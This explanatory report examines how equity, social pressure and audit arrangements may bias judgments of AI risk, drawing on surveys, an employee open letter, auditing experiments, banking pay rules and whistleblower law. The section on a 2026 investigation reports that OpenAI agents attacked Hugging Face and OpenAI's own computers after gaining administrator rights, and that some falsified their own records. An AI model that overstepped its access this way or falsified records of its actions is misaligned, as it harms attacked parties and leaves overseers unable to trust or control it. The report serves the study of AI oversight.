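AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI also asks about small details that only insiders would know, to screen out impostors. The survey could produce much better evidence, but participation is voluntary. People with a grievance have an extra reason to respond, and those who most fear discovery may not respond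 even anonymously.

### Fears about profit, from unnamed staff

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates about unreleased models at the two companies. It reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. Researchers and other staff told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks are.

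Those two complaints describe different failings. An executive who chooses profit over safety knowingly accepts a risk, while one who has lost touch may sincerely underestimate it. Employees see executives' decisions but can only guess at their beliefs, so even well-placed sources may not be able to tell which failing is at work.

The companies dispute this account. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed a recent model's early training to improve security, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". Two dozen people are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 who work at the two companies, so the interviews can't show how common these fears are.

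In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), three former employees and two people familiar with Anthropic said it has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and it now has more than 5,000 staff. A company that grows this fast could become less cautious even if none of its original employees did. Anthropic replied that it remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center".

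### The letter that chief scientists signed

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

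*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*, a copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), contains 1,134 signatures. These included 533 from staff at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among the signatories.

The differences are larger relative to the size of each company. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The last figure is probably too high, because some of the Google signatories work in other parts of the company. Anthropic may employ more people who worry about these risks, but its staff also had the reassurance of seeing that their chief executive had signed.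 The many who didn't sign may have disagreed, or nobody may have asked them.

The signatories of the letter wanted the option of slowing down later, with someone outside the companies to check that everyone was complying. The letter does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

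Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that they asked for this together because a company that slows down alone risks losing to its rivals.

An employee's own finances are another reason to prefer a joint pause. Suppose an engineer has $10 million in equity (the numbers are fictional). The engineer would lose $3 million if their company paused alone and its shares fell by 30%, but $500,000 if every company paused and the shares fell by 5%. The letter asks only for the tools to arrange a joint pause. If the engineer thinks there is a one in ten chance that those tools will lead to one, the expected loss is $50,000, and adding one signature to more than a thousand others barely changes it.

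Signing also carried little risk to most people's careers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, remained anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers, but others may have doubted that their managers would welcome their signing, even though company leaders had endorsed the letter.

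Signing the letter required little sacrifice, so a signature shows what people believe much better than what they would give up. The letter is strong evidence that people at the top of these companies worry about losing control of AI. This makes it harder to argue that their leaders haven't heard about the danger.

The signatories' request could be self-interested, since a joint slowdown might preserve the leading companies' advantage. But sincere people would ask for the same thing if they thought slowing down alone was useless. Their motives are easier to judge by what they support when no agreement with rivals is needed. Mowshowitz, who endorsed the letter, thinks all the leading companies spend far too little on safety research and that each would benefit from spending more, whatever the others do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed but added that he would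 like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

The careful wording helped the letter get so many signatures. Mowshowitz argues that people could sign without endorsing a pause or any particular view of the risks, and considers this a good compromise. Nate Soares objected that the letter was too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of destroying civilization, nobody would begin a statement about it by praising the commute. Both may be right, since far fewer employees would probably have signed a letter describing the danger as Soares does.

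### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the letter, gave up much more for his views. He resigned from Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. In a post viewed more than 115 million times, he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

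Coxon's sacrifice makes it hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. A researcher who wanted to profit from Anthropic's success could have stayed another two months, and Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably kept their vested stock. Coxon still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which might gain if Anthropic fell behind. But he accused AI companies generally of recklessness, so his warning probably wasn't meant to raise OpenAI's value. He also gained a large audience, which some people value, though he couldn't have counted on it.

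Giving up money shows that someone is sincere, but not that they are correct. Coxon's most useful factual statement may be that he had not seen Anthropic, his former employer, compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about what would come next: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A critic has little reason to volunteer that he saw no wrongdoing, so this is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was not openly trading safety for speed in the work he could see. However, he saw only four months of it, and members of a group that sincerely underestimates a risk would not think the group was compromising anything.

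Coxon also described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. This is direct testimony, though from only one person, that staff may exaggerate the threat from rivals, a mistake that suits a company that wants to move quickly.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. His reply suggests that Anthropic's staff can acknowledge the danger and still work there. If the two researchers largely agree about the risk, they must disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. Equity, colleagues and belief in the company's mission could each influence a person's answer.

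### Money, colleagues or the mission

When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, a critic asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity, since he might have to judge whether further training or release was safe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that equity could bias his assessment of the evidence, and that even if he assessed it accurately, the best choice for a shareholder might not be the best for the world. He thought he could be susceptible both to sincerely underestimating a risk and to knowingly accepting one for financial gain.

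Carlsmith decided to accept the equity for now. It would let him give more to charity, but he also valued security, freedom in his later career and the ability to help his family. He planned to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, and to reconsider if his role or influence changed. This is an unusually frank account of an ordinary developer's motives. The plan's weakness is that Carlsmith will judge whether his own equity has become a problem. He pointed out that refusing equity would not remove every financial pressure, since people who want to keep their salaries may also avoid upsetting colleagues.

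Another Anthropic employee replied that equity hardly affects their own decisions. They had found it easy to pledge half of it to charity, and they didn't think about their shares when they argued internally for measures that would cost Anthropic money. They thought their social and professional surroundings distorted their judgment far more. They suggested that even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco might matter ten times as much.

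A critic answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. The experiments on self-serving judgment support the critic, because agents who knew they might be biased still noticed only a small part of their bias. The employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim, and listed other likely sources of bias, including a secure, high-status job, a fear of hurting people's feelings and the pleasure of having inside knowledge.

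The same doubt applies to the employee's claim about social pressure, which also rests on introspection. People may be more comfortable admitting that their friends influence them than that money does. But the claim has some independent support, because agents who were paid a flat fee in Moore and colleagues' experiments were biased even though they had no financial stake in the result.

The pledge to charity doesn't remove the financial conflict either. The employee conceded that someone who plans to give shares away still wants them to be worth more. The employee also argued that owning no shares would leave them with nearly as strong an altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because their colleagues had pledged vastly larger sums to similar causes. If that is right, giving up their own equity would barely change how much the employee wants the company to succeed. But it also means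 that a whole group of colleagues shares the same reason to hope for commercial success, and each can regard it as unselfish.

Money and social pressure are hard to separate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that employees may censor themselves with outside reviewers when everyone at the company gains from a release or a rise in the company's value. A tester who owns no shares may still hesitate to report a problem that would cost colleagues millions of dollars.

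An OpenAI employee said that most people there treat their work as an ordinary job. They care about their pay, their families, and whether they have interesting work and pleasant colleagues, and few hold strong beliefs about where AI is going. OpenAI had roughly doubled its staff every year, and new arrivals from Google or Amazon had brought those companies' habits with them. In this account, most people rarely think about catastrophic risk, so their behavior doesn't depend on biased beliefs about it.

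This probably describes many employees well, but perhaps not those who run safety evaluations or approve releases, who have to think about the risk. Others replied that indifference had not always been normal at OpenAI, and had become so partly because people with strong views left. The employee agreed that selection occurs, saying that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join, and that those who do join often become stressed or feel sidelined and quit. In this employee's experience, managers almost never fire anyone for acting on such worries.

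Belief in the mission can lead employees to accept the same risks that indifference would. Those who trust their own company more than its rivals can think its survival makes AI safer, and accept a risky release to help it survive.

### Who stays, who leaves and who speaks

The public hears from a very unrepresentative group of insiders. Suppose that 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about safety. Over a year, 20 of them leave, as do 45 of the other 900. Ten of the worried leavers criticize the company publicly, and one of the 45 others who left defends it. Ten of the 11 people who speak publicly are therefore worried, although only a tenth of the staff were. The worried share of the remaining staff falls from 10% to 8.6%. Someone relying on former employees' public statements would overestimate how common the worry was, while someone surveying the remaining staff would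 slightly underestimate it.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% of 3,718 AI researchers named existential risk when they could describe in their own words what worried them most about AI. The share was similar in universities and in industry, which is mild evidence against the idea that working for a company makes researchers play down that risk. The evidence is only mild because 3% is about 110 people, most industry researchers don't work at the leading developers, and someone can take a risk seriously without naming it as their greatest worry.

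The opinions of people who leave a company are also hard to interpret because so much changes for them at once. They may lose their equity, see less of their colleagues and stop needing to believe in the mission. If they then consider the company more dangerous, the reason could be any of these changes or the evidence that made them leave.

Anthropic's stock market listing allows a better test of the effect of money, because employees who sell their shares keep the same job and colleagues. Researchers could anonymously ask staff to estimate the risk of the same model before and after a date when they are allowed to sell. If equity strongly biases their judgment, risk estimates should rise among employees who sell most of their shares, compared with colleagues who can't sell yet. The researchers would need to compare people by when the rules let them sell, since some may choose to sell because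 they are already worried.

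## Outside auditors, pay and disclosure

If owning shares can distort how employees judge a model, a company could ask someone without shares to judge it. But an outside auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a financial reason to report favorably, because the company can hire someone else next year if it dislikes the report. Economists have tested a way to remove that incentive in audits of polluting factories in western India.

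### Polluting plants in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly environmental audits for industrial plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler exhaust, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them.

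Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took all 473 eligible plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, left about half under the old rules, and changed four things for the rest:

- **Assignment:** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
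- **Payment:** A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a small profit.
- **Repeat checks:** Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor had been.
- **Pay for accuracy:** In the second year, the fund paid 52,500 rupees to the half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

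The researchers also sent the engineers to some plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect them. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for particles in boiler exhaust, with 73% just below it. The engineers found that 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

The new system cut false reports of this kind by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once (15 of the 34 in the second year), and they reported more violations at the plants where they had nothing to gain by hiding them. Better auditors therefore can't explain the improvement.

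Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

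These results can't be credited to any single part of the new system, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks began together, with a fee almost twice the old price. Pay for accuracy began a year later, and the pollution that auditors reported immediately jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that pay for accuracy had its own effect, but there was no comparison group of plants that had the other changes but not this one.

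Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts probably depend on one another. A well-paid auditor can still take a bribe if nobody checks the audits, and an auditor the plant can replace still profits from a reputation for leniency.

An auditor who writes down a reading without taking it knows the report is false. The Gujarat experiment is therefore mainly evidence about amoral calculators, whereas people who evaluate AI models are more likely to make sincere underestimates. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, agents paid a flat fee still favored the side they represented, so central payment might do little to reduce bias in an auditor who identifies with the company. Random assignment could help more, since it gives the auditor less reason to take the company's side.

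Random assignment also keeps a company from choosing the auditor who gives the lowest risk estimates, which it could otherwise do even if every auditor were honest and unbiased. Suppose five auditors would estimate the chance that a model causes serious damage at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 4%, and the company has promised not to release a model above 1.5%. An auditor drawn at random would stop the release three times in five. A company that hired the auditor whose past estimates were lowest would go ahead every time, and could truthfully say that an independent expert had approved the release.

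### A proposal for auditing AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to audit the leading AI developers. Auditors would check the companies' claims about safety and security against non-public information. They would also examine the whole organization, including models that only staff use and how managers make decisions. The proposal defines four levels of assurance and gives very rough cost estimates.

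| Level | Duration | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, through the interface that outside programmers use, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions, and staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Any system, process or decision, including the models' internal workings | Several million dollars a year |
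| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus computing hardware and unannounced inspections, so as to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend that all leading developers undergo level 1 audits and that the most advanced soon move to level 2. At level 1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At level 2, they can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results but still assume that nobody is actively deceiving them. The two highest levels were not yet feasible in January.

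These audits would be cheap for the companies. At the offering price, the average Anthropic employee's equity would pay for a $5 million annual audit for almost nine years. Several people behind the proposal work for groups that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those groups would benefit from a larger market for audits. That is also a conflict of interest, though a much smaller one than the companies have.

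Existing assessments fall well short of the proposal. Most outside evaluators can use a model only as an ordinary customer would. The few with more access usually have it for a few weeks, and sometimes only days. Evaluators negotiate a confidential contract with each company, and companies take part voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialize full-time in evaluating the safety of advanced AI.

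Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside auditing. Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on an audit's conclusion, but that this is not enough, because auditors may still think they need to reach a favorable conclusion to get future work or access. They list other sources that could provide the money: insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. Insurers are promising because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, at least for accidents small enough to insure. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular alternative, and they cite the Gujarat experiment as one of the few tests of any.

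Companies have begun to offer outside evaluators more access. After Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, Sam Altman promised on September 12, 2026, that OpenAI would do the same. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and considers the groups credible, but writes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a White House accord and did not mention the promise.

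### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows what an outside inquiry can achieve when the company sets the terms. OpenAI and the three investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreed period was June 26 to July 13, but almost all the records the investigators saw were from July 7 or later.

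This scope left out much of what an outsider would need to judge OpenAI's own conduct. The investigators could not assess its safeguards, its internal inquiry or its plans to prevent another attack. They also could not examine the agents' earlier message boards, which dated from May, or the attack on OpenAI's own computers after July 13. OpenAI said it chose June 26 as the start because an agent first gained administrator rights that day, and July 13 as the end because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then. Those dates are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the weeks when staff first noticed the agents' messages and carried on.

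OpenAI originally planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days. On the first visit, it gave them about 80 agent transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the second visit, Wijk and colleagues took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to identify who had written them. They discovered that their transcripts were missing most of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later checked and found that they had roughly 30% of it. OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which it had already given them. With these, they could account for more than 95% of the activity on the main message board.

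The six days made a large difference to the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, and a two-day deadline would have prevented them from finding out. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI chose the first transcripts to mislead them, and the company was still trying to understand the attack itself. But an auditor who accepts a company's selection can miss something important even when the company is being helpful.

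The investigators also depended on OpenAI for their tools. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they used copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had deceived them.

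METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. As a safeguard, they agreed on a statement at the front of the report confirming that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

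Both sides benefited from the arrangement. OpenAI protected its trade secrets and got an outside account of the attack, which its spokesperson later cited in response to California's lawsuit. The investigators got over a thousand unredacted transcripts and call the exercise "an excellent precedent".

They also disclose in a footnote that METR relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

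This conflict of interest would remain even if a central fund paid METR's bills. Investigators also have an unselfish reason to want continued access, since the public would learn less without it. That makes the conflict harder to notice and resist, much like an employee's belief that the company must succeed for the good of the world. Researchers could measure the conflict's effect by giving the same records to two teams, only one of which hopes to work with the company again, and comparing their reports.

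### What Gujarat had that AI auditing lacks

In Gujarat, an engineer could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney ten days later. A fund can't reward AI auditors for accuracy in the same way, because nobody can measure the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe. Paying auditors for finding problems would be simpler, but it would encourage them to exaggerate.

A second team can check some of an AI auditor's work by repeating it. The team could rerun a random 20% of a company's safety evaluations on the same model and compare the results, and Brundage and colleagues include something similar at level 2. Rerunning the evaluations would show whether the company had run its tests as described, but not whether they were the right tests or whether the model had behaved well because it recognized them.

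Auditors in Gujarat also didn't need confidential information. They only had to enter the plant and take samples, and the state could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. An AI auditor may need access to the model's internal workings, its training records and private messages between managers. If the developer can refuse that access, its power to do so may influence an auditor as much as a fee would. Auditors paid from a central fund would therefore also need a right of access that the company can't withdraw after a critical report.

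Gujarat had dozens of audit firms with similar skills, which made random assignment easy. Few groups evaluate AI models, and they are specialized, so an expert on biological weapons can't replace an expert on deception. A regulator could still choose at random among the two or three groups qualified for each task, or at least stop the company from choosing. Gujarat's three-year limit on auditing the same plant may be harder to copy, since the deepest audits in Brundage and colleagues' proposal last for years. Long engagements would help auditors understand a company, but auditors could also come to trust the company instead of checking it, as Boeing's regulator did.

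Finally, the plants had a reason to care about the auditors' reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. More honest audits would probably not have reduced pollution if nobody had acted on the results.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

Outside auditors can't replace the people inside a company who test models every day, so some critics propose that companies give cash instead of equity to everyone responsible for judging whether a model is safe to build or release. A tester who raised a safety concern would then lose nothing if the share price fell.

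Cost is the most obvious objection, but it is weak if the rule covers few people. If each researcher earns $900,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity, replacing that equity with cash would cost $600 million a year for 1,000 researchers and $30 million a year for the 50 who run safety evaluations.

Recruitment is a more serious problem. People who expect a company to grow value its shares above today's price, so receiving that price in cash instead looks like a pay cut. Good researchers might therefore avoid safety evaluation or hesitate to move into it from another team. The company could offer evaluators more cash. It would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, since programmers and managers influence safety judgments too.

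Paying evaluators in cash from now on would still leave them with the shares they already own. Under the rules of Anthropic's listing, an employee who sold as early as possible would still hold 55% of their stock after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Anthropic could buy the rest, but doing so for 50 people with average holdings would cost about $1.2 billion. Evaluators who came from a rival may have the opposite conflict, because they could gain if their new employer did badly.

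Owning equity may make evaluators' warnings more convincing but less frequent. Some people think evaluators should own equity because colleagues may listen more readily to someone who shares their stake in the company, and because a warning is more convincing when the employee stands to lose a lot of money by giving it. This is a fair point about companies that would otherwise ignore their evaluators. But if equity makes most evaluators stay silent or sincerely see less danger, the few remaining warnings will not make up for the missing ones. If a company believes only warnings that cost employees a fortune, it should change how it handles warnings.

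Cash also leaves prestige, friendship and belief in the company's mission untouched, and staff disagree about whether these matter more than equity.

The proposal's largest gap is that it doesn't change what executives stand to gain. Paying evaluators in cash would improve the advice they give, but executives make the decisions and hold far more equity than the evaluators do.

Other designs try to reward good judgment directly. A company could pay evaluators a large prize if their warnings proved correct, but few people can rely on such uncertain income, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to pay the prize. It could instead issue shares that pay out only if AI benefits the world. That would reward the right outcome, but someone would have to decide when the condition had been met, and employees could reasonably doubt that they would ever be paid.

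### Deferred pay and clawback in banking

Banks have more experience with changing the pay of people who take risks. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in many countries made banks hold back part of senior staff's bonuses for several years. Some also required clawback, which lets a bank recover a bonus it has already paid if it later discovers misconduct or serious losses. British rules from 2016 made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for part of their bonuses.

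The case for these rules rests partly on what executives took home before the crash. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated in *The Wages of Failure* that the top five executives at Bear Stearns received about $1.4 billion from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and those at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion. When both firms collapsed in 2008, the executives lost heavily on the shares they still held, but they had already made fortunes.

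However, making executives hold more shares for longer would not necessarily have helped, because deferring pay can't deter people from a risk they don't believe in. Fahlenbrach and Stulz's *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and possibly did worse. The chief executives had generally not sold their shares in advance, so most probably didn't see the danger.

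Deferred pay seems to work better when it resembles a debt owed to the executive. *Inside Debt, Bank Default Risk, and Performance during the Crisis* (Bennett, Güntay and Unal, 2015) compared chief executives' pensions and other deferred pay with their shareholdings. Banks where the pensions and deferred pay were larger relative to the shareholdings were less likely to default and performed better. Such pay doesn't grow when a gamble succeeds, but the executive can lose it if the bank fails. However, banks that were already cautious may have preferred to pay their executives this way, so the pay may not have caused the caution.

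In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) modeled the effects of deferring bank managers' pay. They found that moderate deferral can lead managers to take more care under some conditions, but very long deferral backfires. Because people value distant pay less, it becomes too expensive for the bank to reward them for being careful.

These findings suggest that AI companies should defer evaluators' pay in cash rather than equity. An evaluator who must hold shares for five years will share in any loss that becomes public in that time, but will also have a reason to keep bad news private until then. Call and colleagues' study of stock options and whistleblowing points to the same danger. If the company instead set aside a fixed sum and canceled it if someone concealed a test result, the evaluator would gain nothing from a higher share price. The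 company should not cancel the money merely because a model later caused harm, since that would give evaluators a new reason to hide the harm.

Executives could have part of their pay deferred in the same way. This might discourage them from knowingly accepting risks that would become visible within a few years, but it would do much less to discourage them from risking a rare catastrophe, which may come after the deferral ends.

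### Disclosing a conflict of interest

Disclosure is easier than changing anyone's pay. A company could state in each system card how much equity the people who approved it own, so that readers can allow for the bias. But readers may not know how much to allow, and the people disclosing may behave differently afterward.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested both possibilities in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They asked students to guess the value of the coins in a jar and paid them for accuracy. These students saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but got advice from other students who could examine it closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high.

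| Adviser's reward | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For high guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For high guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. The guessers became more skeptical and marked the advice down by about $6 on average instead of about $3. But the advice had risen by $4, so their guesses were still higher than if they had never learned about the conflict. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the skepticism they expected, and some may have felt entitled to put their own interests first because the guessers had been warned.

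These advisers were students who would never meet their clients again, and their clients could not punish them. In *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, Church and Kuang (2009) let people who received biased advice penalize the adviser. With sanctions available, disclosure reduced the bias, because clients knew when to be suspicious and advisers knew that clients could penalize them.

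Disclosure can also help by leading people to avoid conflicts of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to avoid it, and their advice was less biased as a result.

An AI company that only publishes its evaluators' shareholdings would be closer to the coin-jar experiment, because most readers can neither correct for the bias nor penalize anyone. METR's footnote has a similar weakness, since readers learn that the relationship with OpenAI affected some decisions, but not which ones or by how much. Nothing suggests, however, that writing the footnote made the investigators more lenient.

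Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' financial ties and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Under their proposal, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them. The proposal allows this exception because many of the best-qualified people used to work at AI companies and still own equity, which is hard to sell while a company is private. Anthropic's listing has begun to make selling easier for its former employees.

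## Whistleblowing, power to stop a release, and law

Outside auditors have to discover what employees may already know. In other industries, employees have exposed more corporate fraud than auditors have, and many of those employees lost their jobs for it.

### Who exposes fraud and what it costs them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

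Rewards seem to have led more employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such lawsuits are more likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for other features of each industry. Successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million.

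Legal protection alone did less than rewards. In 2002 Congress gave new protection against retaliation to employees who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that it had any effect, though they had only about two years of data from after the change. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% (only about 14 people) said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or lost many of their responsibilities.

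Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample of more than 5,000 False Claims Act lawsuits. Three appeals court decisions had raised the likely rewards in only some parts of the country. Where rewards rose, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department investigated the average lawsuit for 36.5% longer, and more cases ended in settlements, so the extra lawsuits were probably not frivolous. Employees were no less likely to have raised the problem inside the company first.

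In their lawsuits, most of these employees said their employer had ignored the problem. More than a third said it had fired them, and only 21% described no retaliation, though people who are suing a company have a reason to describe it harshly. Their later incomes were up to 8.6% lower than those of similar colleagues, or about $6,500 a year. They could expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover that loss for about 21 years. But the researchers estimated incomes from the neighborhoods where people lived, so they would have missed any loss of pay that didn't make someone move.

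A $140,000 reward would give staff at a leading AI company little reason to report misconduct, because it is about 0.3% of the average Anthropic employee's equity at the offering price. Stock options may already discourage staff from reporting.

Rewards may also prevent some fraud. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* describes research by Berger and Lee on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created rewards for reporting securities fraud. Among companies not previously exposed to state whistleblower laws, a score estimating fraud risk fell by up to 22%. But the threat of being reported deters people who know they have something to hide, and a manager who sincerely thinks a model is safe doesn't expect a colleague to expose anything.

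### Whistleblower law in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. The European Union has a reporting channel and general protections for whistleblowers. The main American proposal was still a bill in August 2026.

| Law | People it protects | What they must be reporting |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of the law's rules for AI developers |
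| EU AI Act and 2019 whistleblower directive | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors | A breach of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Employees, plus contractors in a June 2026 version | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a breach of the law |

SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing these employees for going to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors every quarter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with giving staff a secure channel and reminding them of their rights.

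However, the protection covers few people. It does not cover an engineer on a product team who sees a worrying log, although California's general whistleblower law protects that engineer if they report a breach of the law. An analysis for the California Legislature lists late amendments that removed contractors from the protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, also reports that late changes narrowed who qualifies.

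The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act in November 2025. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive, which forbids retaliation, was due to cover those reports from August 2026. Dey and colleagues note that the directive doesn't require member states to pay rewards.

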